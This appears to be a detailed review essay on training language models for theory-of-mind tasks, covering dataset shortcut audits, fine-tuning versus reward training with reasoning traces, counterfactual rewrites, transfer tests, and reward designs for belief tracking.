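The wording check is weaker than its limit of 0.15 suggests because it averages scores over features. If three of four features score 0, the fourth would have to score 0.60 for the average to reach 0.15. On two-option questions, a feature with that score would predict the right answer about 92% of the time.

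A model could also combine cues. If three cues were each right 68% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right 76% of the time. None of the cues would fail the dataset on its own, but a model could learn to use all three during training. On four-option questions like ToMATO's, a cue could be right 44% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and still pass, because its normalised mutual information would be only about 0.05.

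Mixing question types can also hide a shortcut. A rule that correctly answered every question in one quarter of a two-option dataset and guessed on the rest would score 62.5% overall. If the researchers scored the rule only on the whole dataset, they would miss the shortcut, even though a quarter of the questions required no reasoning about anyone.

Zhong and colleagues call the datasets that passed their audit "shortcut-free", but the audit can't rule out every shortcut. They acknowledge as a limitation that it may have missed some, and they estimate that language models find about 80% of the simple ones. This is one reason they later tested their trained models on counterfactual rewrites.

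### Training on a dataset that failed

To find out how shortcuts affect a model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They used answer-only fine-tuning, reward training with a reasoning trace, and reward training with only an answer.

| Training on ExploreToM | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
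| none | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| answer-only fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| reward training with a trace | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| reward training without a trace | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three methods raised the 7B model's ExploreToM score to between 94% and 96% and lowered its Hi-ToM score by eight to ten points. Because the method made so little difference, Zhong and colleagues attribute these changes to the data.

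The training taught the models more than the rules in the audit. The three ExploreToM rules miss 9% of the questions, so a model that scored 95.8% must have answered at least half of those correctly. It may have tracked some beliefs or learned more detailed rules.

The drop on Hi-ToM does suggest that the models learned the container rule. We can use the same kind of calculation to find the Hi-ToM accuracy of a model that always answers with the object's real location, which in ExploreToM is usually the last container mentioned. This calculation uses the single-scene assumptions and also assumes that every move goes to a new container.

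| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the real location (calculated) | 100% | 39% | 16% | 10% | 8% | 34.5% |

The trained 7B models scored between 34.0% and 35.3%, which is very close to what this rule would score if the test had equal numbers of questions from all five orders, as Hi-ToM does. The match could still be a coincidence. Sarangi and Salam's 7B model, trained only on ExploreToM's prose stories, scored 37.1% on orders 1 to 4, where the rule would score 18%, so that model must have been doing something else at least some of the time. Scores by order for Zhong and colleagues' models would help test whether they use the rule, since a model using it should get nearly every factual question right and fewer than one in ten of the fourth-order ones.

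The experiment did not include a model trained on a cleaner dataset and tested on Hi-ToM, so some of the drop could come from narrow training of any kind. In a separate experiment, answer-only fine-tuning on OpenToM, which passed the audit, lowered the 7B model's score on ToMATO by nearly 11 points. Hi-ToM is also an imperfect test of transfer because it failed the same audit.

Zhong and colleagues also conclude from the ExploreToM scores that shortcuts hide the benefit of a larger model, since the 3B and 7B models scored about the same, and that shortcuts reverse the ranking of the training methods. On ExploreToM, the 7B model did best with reward training without a trace and worst with a trace, while on the datasets that passed, training with a trace came first. But the reversal rests on a difference of 1.8 points among scores that were all above 94%, which suggests that ExploreToM can't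 rank the methods at all.

The audit bears directly on the study by Lu and colleagues, whose training questions and tests all came from datasets that failed it. Zhong and colleagues reproduced the finding that answer-only fine-tuning matches reward training on these benchmarks, so the conclusion in Lo's slides that the study's findings "may not be true" is too harsh on that result. The audit also supports Lu and colleagues' own suspicion of the data, and weakens only the idea that the result would hold for theory-of-mind questions in general.

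Zhong and colleagues consider the failed datasets acceptable for evaluation and harmful only for training. This is reasonable for a model that has had no chance to learn a dataset's rules, but not for one trained on stories from the same script.

### Grading the traces after shortcut training

The researchers also had language models grade the reasoning traces out of 10, before and after reward training on ExploreToM.

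| | Logical consistency | Faithfulness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.5 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Reward-trained on ExploreToM | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

Logical consistency almost vanished, while faithfulness became nearly perfect. The faithfulness score measures whether a trace sticks to the story without inventing events. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model relying on a shortcut can reach its answer in a few words without making anything up. A trace consisting only of "the flashlight is in the toolbox" could score 10 for faithfulness if the flashlight was there, even if the question was about someone who believed it was elsewhere.

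The name of the score adds to the confusion, because researchers who study reasoning traces usually call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A one-line trace that restates the answer could be perfectly faithful to the story and reveal nothing about the shortcut that produced the answer. Such a trace is less likely to score highly on Lu and colleagues' factual alignment scale. They instruct the grader to give 5 out of 10 to a trace that omits key details, and 10 only to a trace whose relevant details are all accurate and clearly support the reasoning.

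The drop in logical consistency scores is good evidence that the model stopped writing out its reasoning, but weaker evidence that it could no longer reason. Zhong and colleagues define the score as internal coherence and the absence of contradictions. A very short trace has little room for contradictions, so the graders seem to have marked traces down for missing steps. Many ExploreToM questions need few steps. If a story has only one room, for example, a trace can be complete with just a statement of that fact.

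The result also differs from that of Lu and colleagues, whose 7B models kept writing long traces and whose 7B-1M model's coherence score rose. Lu and colleagues mixed ExploreToM with Hi-ToM-style stories and graded the traces on fourth-order questions, which give a model more to write about. Zhong and colleagues also used a starting learning rate of 0.00002, 40 times the 0.0000005 that Lu and colleagues used. Either difference could account for the shorter traces in Zhong and colleagues' study.

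A more informative score would count how many of the moves and departures relevant to the question appear correctly in a trace. A trace that included none of them would score zero, even if its one remaining sentence was accurate.

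## June 2026: reward training on audited stories

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the comparison of training methods on the four datasets that had passed their audit: OpenToM, ToMATO, and the two video datasets, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Reward training with a reasoning trace did better than answer-only fine-tuning on these four, whereas the two methods had matched on the datasets that failed.

The models were again Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They were trained for two passes over either 2,800 questions from OpenToM or 2,500 newly generated questions in the style of ToMATO. In reward training, the model wrote eight answers per question, and each answer received a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for using the right format. For comparison, the researchers ran reward training without reasoning, in which the model answered directly and was rewarded only for being correct.

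| Training | OpenToM, 3B | OpenToM, 7B | ToMATO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.57% | 46.43% | 67.50% |
| answer-only fine-tuning | 77.43% | 83.14% | 87.92% |
| reward training without reasoning | 60.14% | 78.71% | 87.09% |
| reward training with reasoning | 83.00% | 89.14% | 90.00% |

On the two video datasets, reward training with reasoning averaged 82.20% and fine-tuning 74.75%, a gain of 7.45 points, although the paper's text reports 10.55. Methods that leave the model untrained scored much lower. On OpenToM, the 7B model reached 49.71% with SimToM's two prompts and 56.86% with AutoToM, which has the model propose hypotheses about a character's mental state and score them against the character's actions.

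### Which questions improved

OpenToM's categories show where the 7B model's six-point gain over fine-tuning came from.

| Question | Order | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reward, no reasoning | Reward, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object still in its first place? | first | 49% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| | second | 51% | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Where exactly is it? | first | 48% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
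| | second | 33% | 68% | 71% | 85% |
| How full or accessible is the container? | first | 55% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| | second | 53% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| How does the observer feel about the move? | | 36% | 65% | 36% | 76% |

Fine-tuning and reward training with reasoning both averaged 95.00% on first-order questions. On second-order questions, fine-tuning averaged 77.33% and reward training with reasoning averaged 87.67%. Second-order questions account for about three quarters of reward training's overall gain over fine-tuning, and questions about feelings account for the rest. The largest gain, from 68% to 85%, was on questions about where one character thinks another believes the object is. These questions require belief tracking but no further inference, so this is the most relevant result in the table.

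The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per row. If so, the 17-point gain is roughly three standard errors, and gaps of two or three points in a single row mean little.

The fine-tuned baseline may have been undertrained. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned with a starting learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate they used for reward training, and both methods made two passes through the data. A fine-tuned model that had mastered the first-order questions but was still improving on the second-order ones would produce the same pattern. Trying several learning rates for fine-tuning would test this.

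The test questions may also be about stories the model saw in training. OpenToM has only 696 stories with many questions about each, and the researchers describe sampling questions rather than stories. If they sampled at random, 2,800 training questions would cover about 98% of the stories. Both methods would have had the same advantage, so the overlap wouldn't explain the gap between them, but it would make 89% a poor estimate of how the model would do on a new story.

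Oh and colleagues provide a partial check, because OpenToM was one of their four datasets. They used only its yes-or-no question about whether the object is still where it started, and they used the same learning rate for both methods.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Reward training with free reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 65.6% | 61.1% | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.0% | 52.9% | −16.1 |
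| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.5% | 78.8% | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.1% | 91.6% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.2% | 53.4% | −10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.8% | 71.6% | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 88.9% | +5.0 |

Reward training did better only for the 7B and 8B models. The 7B gain is close to the 2.5 points that Zhong and colleagues found on the same kind of question. For the 3B model, Zhong and colleagues found a gain of three points, but Oh and colleagues found a loss of about three points. The test had 416 questions, so differences of this size could be noise. Oh and colleagues did not use the questions about exact locations, where the largest gain appeared, so nobody has yet reproduced that gain independently.

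### Reward training without reasoning

Reward training without reasoning produced scores 10.43 points lower on OpenToM and 2.91 points lower on ToMATO than reward training with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that theory of mind benefits specifically from combining the two, because a model has difficulty working out the logical turns in these questions without writing out its reasoning.

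Much of the OpenToM gap comes from the questions about feelings, where the possible answers are positive, neutral and negative. The model trained without reasoning scored 36% on them, the same as the untrained model and close to chance. On the other six rows, which involve tracking an object, that model averaged 85.83%, the fine-tuned model 86.17% and the model reward-trained with reasoning 91.33%, so reasoning added about five points.

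The fine-tuned model doesn't write any reasoning either, yet it reached 65% on the questions about feelings, so the lack of written reasoning can't fully explain why the other model stayed at 36%. A more likely cause is that GRPO teaches a model nothing when all eight answers to a question earn the same reward. A model that answers directly tends to give the same answer each time. If it picks one option with 95% probability, all eight answers agree about two thirds of the time. When a model writes a trace first, the traces differ and lead to different answers, so GRPO has different rewards to compare.

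The 3B model's scores fit this explanation. On the second-order question of whether the object is still in its first place, it scored 50% both before training and after reward training without reasoning, but 81% after fine-tuning. Counting how often all eight answers agreed during training would show how much of the gap this explanation accounts for.

### The 3B model's traces

Lu and colleagues had reported that reasoning collapsed in 3B models, so it matters what reasoning a 3B model produces after training on better stories. But Zhong and colleagues give only answer scores for their 3B model. The accuracies they list beside their trace tests are the 7B model's.

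Those scores are indirect evidence that the 3B model's traces were somewhat useful. With reasoning, it scored 83.00% on OpenToM, almost the same as the fine-tuned 7B model and nearly 23 points higher than the 3B model trained without reasoning. But varied traces could help a model learn during training even if they contain little sound reasoning, and a short trace might be enough for most of these questions.

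Oh and colleagues print a trace from their reward-trained 3B model on an OpenToM story. Simon and Anderson see a pear in a pantry. Anderson leaves briefly, and Simon moves the pear to the dining table for him. When Anderson comes back, the pear is gone. The question is whether, from Anderson's perspective, the pear is still in its initial location. The model wrote that Anderson found the pear missing, and then that it is no longer in its initial location because Simon moved it and Anderson did not move it back.

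The trace is longer than the collapsed ones Lu and colleagues describe, and its answer is right. It starts with what Anderson found but ends by reasoning about where the pear really is. Both lead to the same answer here, so the trace can't show which one the model relied on. The 0.5B model also answered correctly, but it wrote falsely that Anderson had moved the pear. On average, the 3B model's free reasoning was 2.4 times as long as the if-then rules that another copy learned to write, so its reasoning had not shrunk to nothing. Without the length of its traces before training, we can't tell whether they got shorter.

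### Changing the story so that the answer changes

To test whether their models had learned cues that the audit missed, Zhong and colleagues made counterfactual rewrites of OpenToM and ToMATO items. GPT-5 found the words that determined the answer, changed them so that a different answer became correct, and checked the result. Their example is changing "like" to "dislike". For a belief question, the edit would change what a character saw, for example by having Lily stay and see Avery's move in the tangerine scene.

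The researchers report a lower bound on flip consistency, the share of items a model answers correctly in the original that it also answers correctly after the rewrite, because accuracy on the rewritten items alone doesn't measure how often a model gets both versions right.

The derivation takes two steps. Let a be the accuracy on the originals and b the accuracy on the rewrites. The model is wrong on a share 1 − a of the originals and 1 − b of the rewrites. Even if those errors never fall on the same pair, it is wrong somewhere in at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pairs, so

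share with both versions right ≥ 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

Dividing by a restricts this to items whose original version the model got right:

flip consistency ≥ (a + b − 1) / a

For reward training with reasoning on OpenToM, the lower bound is (0.8914 + 0.8124 − 1) / 0.8914 = 0.79. For answer-only fine-tuning, it is (0.8314 + 0.6600 − 1) / 0.8314 = 0.59. Flip consistency is also at most min(a, b) / a, because the share with both versions right can't exceed the smaller of a and b. The paper does not use this upper bound.

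| Dataset and training | Original | Rewritten | Drop | Flip consistency, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, fine-tuning | 83.14% | 66.00% | 17.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| OpenToM, reward with reasoning | 89.14% | 81.24% | 7.90 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| ToMATO, fine-tuning | 87.92% | 73.80% | 14.12 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| ToMATO, reward with reasoning | 90.00% | 85.33% | 4.67 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

On each dataset, the fine-tuned model's highest possible consistency is about equal to the reward-trained model's lowest possible consistency, so the reward-trained model is almost certainly more consistent. Counting the pairs with two right answers would have been simpler, and the researchers could have done so because they ran the models on both versions.

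The rewrites don't seem to be harder in themselves, since the untrained model scored 45% and 46% on the two versions of OpenToM and 69% and 68% on the two versions of ToMATO. So the drops after training come from something the models learned. During fine-tuning, the 7B model learned more cues that stop working when the story changes.

Zhong and colleagues say that most of the reward-trained model's remaining errors came from edits that left the right answer unclear. They don't give the number of such errors or say whether they checked the fine-tuned model's errors the same way. Leaving out the unclear items could raise both scores.

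The combined scores also mix edits to what characters like with edits to what they saw. A model could respond correctly to "dislike" without tracking who was in the room. Scores for the location questions alone would be better evidence of belief tracking, particularly on edits where someone leaves, stays or looks back.

### Transfer

Zhong and colleagues also tested the trained models on harder questions, new settings and other datasets.

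| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reward with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.67% | 65.33% | 74.33% |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.22% | 81.74% | 84.78% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46.33% | 75.99% | 88.22% |
| MMToM-QA, apartments | MMToM-QA, five other settings | 47.80% | 66.99% | 80.86% |
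| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The fine-tuning score for the five MMToM-QA settings is the mean of their separate scores. The paper reports 68.99%, which seems to be an error.

Training only on first-order OpenToM questions improved the model's performance on second-order ones. Reward training with reasoning helped nine points more than fine-tuning, a gap nearly as wide as when both methods included second-order questions in training. However, the unseen questions came from the same collection and probably from the same stories.

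On ToMATO's second-order questions, the reward-trained model outscored the fine-tuned one by only three points. About three quarters of that gap came from questions about what a character knows, on which the models scored 87.79% and 76.53%. On questions about what a character believes, the kind closest to a Sally-Anne test, they scored 84.51% and 83.63%, so reward training had almost no advantage over fine-tuning.

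GPT-5 rewrote the OpenToM stories in new settings but kept their logic. The fine-tuned model lost 7.15 points on the rewritten stories, so some of what it had learned depended on household wording. The reward-trained model lost less than one point, but it could still be relying on a rule about the plot, since moving a story from a kitchen to a hospital doesn't change who leaves and who moves the object.

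Training on OpenToM and testing on ToMATO is the best test of transfer, because both datasets passed the audit and come from different sources. Reward training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points, about an eighth of the 22.5 points gained by training on ToMATO itself. Fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered the score by 10.7 points, so reward training at least avoided the harm that narrow training can do.

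The larger gain of nine points on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because that dataset failed the audit. Three short rules about rooms and containers score 91% on it, so a model could improve by getting better at reporting the places a story mentions. The reward-trained model had not trained on ExploreToM, so it probably had not learned those exact rules. To show whether its belief tracking improved, it could be scored separately on stories with more than one room, using questions where the last container is the wrong answer.

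Sarangi and Salam found no clear transfer to OpenToM from training on datasets that later failed the audit. Results from Zhong and colleagues suggest better training stories help, but mostly within one collection.

### What the traces contribute

On the audited data, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the 7B model's traces out of 10 without knowing which model had written them.

| Dataset | Model | Logical consistency | Faithfulness to the story | Efficiency |
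|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | untrained | 4.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| OpenToM | reward-trained | 8.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| ToMATO | untrained | 5.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| ToMATO | reward-trained | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

After the same training on ExploreToM, logical consistency fell to 1.0, so the choice of training stories strongly affected whether the model kept writing connected reasoning. This is the study's best evidence that stories without obvious shortcuts prevent traces from shrinking to a bare answer, at least at 7B.

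Zhong and colleagues also removed the final answers from the traces and gave the rest to the untrained 7B model, much as Lu and colleagues had done with GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO, about two thirds of the gain from training in each case. The earlier objection applies here too, because the reasoning in a trace can give away the answer. On a yes-or-no question, a clause saying that the character did not see the move nearly gives the answer. The result shows that the traces contain useful information, but not that the trained model needed it.

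Three PhD students then sorted the trained model's wrong answers, and the researchers kept the labels that at least two students agreed on. In about half of the genuine mistakes, the model lost track of which person or object the question was about, for example by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order.

In about 15% of the errors, the reasoning in the trace was correct but the model chose an option that didn't follow from it. These cases make up under 2% of all OpenToM questions. A shortcut would produce correct answers with faulty traces, but the students did not examine correct answers, so nobody knows how many had faulty traces.

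To see which sentences the model attended to, the students marked the sentences that settle the answer in 100 items. In 89% of the items, all the marked sentences were among the three that received the most attention in the model's last layer while it wrote its reasoning and answer. (If an item had more than three marked sentences, the top three all had to be marked.) Chance can't explain this, because in a 15-sentence story with two marked sentences, three sentences picked at random would include both only 3% of the time.

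The 89% is weak evidence of belief tracking, because attention maps don't show what determined an answer and the paper gives no such figure for the untrained or fine-tuned models. The marked sentences can also fit a simpler method of looking up where an object had been. In one story, Gael and Ruben see some grapes in an envelope, Ruben leaves, and Gael hides the grapes somewhere else. The marked sentences are the one that places the grapes in the envelope and the one in which Gael moves them. The sentence in which Ruben leaves isn't marked, although his belief is false because he missed the move. Hiding that sentence from the model's attention, as You and colleagues did with paragraphs, would test whether the answer depends on it.

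### Rewarding the steps

In all of this training, the reward depended only on the answer and the format. Since half of the mistakes were about whose mind the question concerned, Zhong and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for identifying this correctly. Along with its reasoning, the model had to state, for each level of the question, who holds the thought and whom or what it is about. For "Where does Avery think Lily thinks the tangerine is?", it would name Avery thinking about Lily, then Lily thinking about the tangerine. The model could earn the extra point only if every pair was right.

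This raised accuracy from 89.14% to 90.56% on OpenToM and from 90.00% to 91.92% on ToMATO, gains of 1.42 and 1.92 points. Replacing GRPO with DAPO, a 2025 variant, gained 1.70 points on OpenToM without any new reward. The small gains aren't surprising, because a model can copy the names from the question in the right order. The reward therefore trains it to parse the question and doesn't depend on what anyone saw.

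Oh and colleagues had their models write if-then rules. The reward was +2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, with another +0.5 if the output included a rule with the word "if" and −0.5 if it didn't. Averaged over the four datasets and five sizes of Qwen model, the rule-writing models scored 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for free reasoning. But the rule-writing models had first practised on 70 to 83 examples from each dataset, with rules supplied by GPT-5 mini, and the free-reasoning models had not. Without that practice, the advantage was only 0.84 points, and the practice added another 5.95.

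So most of the gain came from a few dozen worked examples before reward training. Zhong and colleagues say they didn't try this kind of warm-up, and they had no baseline fine-tuned on written reasoning. Oh and colleagues did have one, but it learned from GPT-5 mini's rules, which were sometimes faulty, so it doesn't show how well fine-tuning on checked reasoning would work. A story script that records who saw each event could write such reasoning without errors.

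Other groups have tried to reward the content of the reasoning:

| Work | What earns the extra reward | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) | distinct words such as "belief" and "intention" in the trace, up to a limit | a model can use the words without the reasoning |
| *MindPower* (2025) | overlap with a reference chain from perception to action | someone has to supply the chain, and sound reasoning that takes another route earns less |
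| *BASIS* (2026) | a correct statement of the user's belief and profile, scored apart from the solution | the solution need not depend on the stated belief |
| *MindZero* | hypotheses about a person's mind that make the person's actions likely | a hypothesis can fit the action and still be wrong |

All four also use other rewards or training steps. *BASIS* comes closest to rewarding a correct belief. It gives a weight of 0.25 each to the belief and the profile, 0.4 to the solution and 0.1 to the format. If each part scores between 0 and 1, a correctly formatted response with the right belief and profile but a useless solution gets 0.6, while one with a perfect solution but the wrong belief and profile gets 0.5. The same scheme would suit templated stories, where the script tracks each character's belief after each event and could score every step of a trace.

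Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality vs Counterfactual*, took a different approach, by rewarding a model for depending on the order of events. Their model answers questions about what the wearer of a camera believes, wants and will do next. For each question, it writes one group of answers after seeing the video in its real order and another after seeing the frames shuffled. A correct answer earns a bonus of α if

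share right on the real order > μ × share right on the shuffled order

The bonus is meant to discourage answers based on a single frame, but the main results use α = 0.3 and μ = 0.8. A model that ignores order would do equally well on both versions, and any positive number is larger than 0.8 times itself, so the model would always receive the bonus on its correct answers. Only μ = 1 requires the real order to help. Accuracy was 84.00% with μ = 1, 84.67% with 0.8, and 85.33% with 0.6, compared with 82.67% for ordinary reward training. The test had 150 questions, so the largest gain is four questions.

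On 120 questions from another dataset, the method scored 57.50% and ordinary reward training scored 52.50%, a difference of six questions. A version for written stories could compare the original story with one in which the character stays in the room. The bonus would then depend on who saw what, which none of these rewards checks directly.

### Generating harder stories

Zhong and colleagues used no questions above the second order in training or testing, because every dataset they found with deeper questions failed the audit. Their results therefore can't show whether written reasoning helps a model track three or four characters' beliefs about one another, the case where Lu and colleagues had seen the steepest gains.

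Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026), in *OSCToM*, generate stories with questions up to the fourth order. They focus on what they call observer-self conflict, in which one character attributes a belief to another that contradicts what the first character knows. At the end of the first tangerine scene, for example, Avery knows that the tangerine is in the blue crate but thinks Lily believes it is in the red bottle.

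Reinforcement learning trains the story generator here, not the model that answers the questions. The generator chooses among 15 actions, such as lying about a location or watching through a one-way mirror. Six small classifiers, trained to imitate the judgments of Llama 3.3 70B, then score the story. One rejects stories without a false belief, and the others set the reward:

reward = 0.40 × conflict + 0.30 × depth + 0.15 × deception + 0.075 × social complexity + 0.075 × changes over time

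Llama 3.3 70B turns the plots into prose, and the answers come from the generator's record of each character's beliefs. Srishty and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 15,000 stories, first on those with first- and second-order questions and then on all of them. The fine-tuning was answer-only, with each training example consisting of a story, a question and an answer.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | After training on OSCToM |
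|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 64.3% | 79.5% |
| Hi-ToM | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| BigToM | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| FANToM | 66.0% | 76.0% |

The score fell slightly on Hi-ToM, the only one of these tests with third- and fourth-order questions, although the training data was meant to teach deep nesting. The ten-point gain on FANToM is the most interesting, since its dialogues are unlike the generated stories. The FANToM scores that Srishty and colleagues list are all multiples of half a point, except for one taken from the ExploreToM paper. This suggests a test of about 200 questions, which would make the gain roughly two standard errors. ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM also failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues.

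The paper's two main scores on FANToM, 76% for its own model and 0.2% for ExploreToM, can't be comparable. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0%, so the 0.2% probably comes from a stricter measure, perhaps one that requires correct answers to every question about a conversation. Srishty and colleagues also report that their model answers 5.7 times faster than ExploreToM's search. But Sclar and colleagues use that search to write stories, and a model trained on those stories answers without searching.

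The evidence that reinforcement learning improved the stories is weak. The four algorithms the researchers tried produced almost the same average difficulty, between 0.515 and 0.519 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the one they chose had the lowest. They don't compare that algorithm with choosing actions at random. The classifiers also measure features that should make a story hard, whereas ExploreToM's search measures how often a model gets the questions wrong. Srishty and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may learn to write stories that only look difficult.

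Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ToM-Synth*, argue that researchers should stop training on benchmarks because it produces narrow overfitting. They combine social factors systematically into 6,912 units and generate four training items from each, for a total of 27,648. They report that reward training on these items improves models of several families and sizes on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense, and also on maths, science and logic. Gains that broad could come from better general reasoning or from practice at answering in the required form, so they are not specific evidence of belief tracking. Combining factors systematically is also a kind of script, so the items could contain shortcuts of their own. Running the audit on them, and on OSCToM's stories, would be an easy first check.
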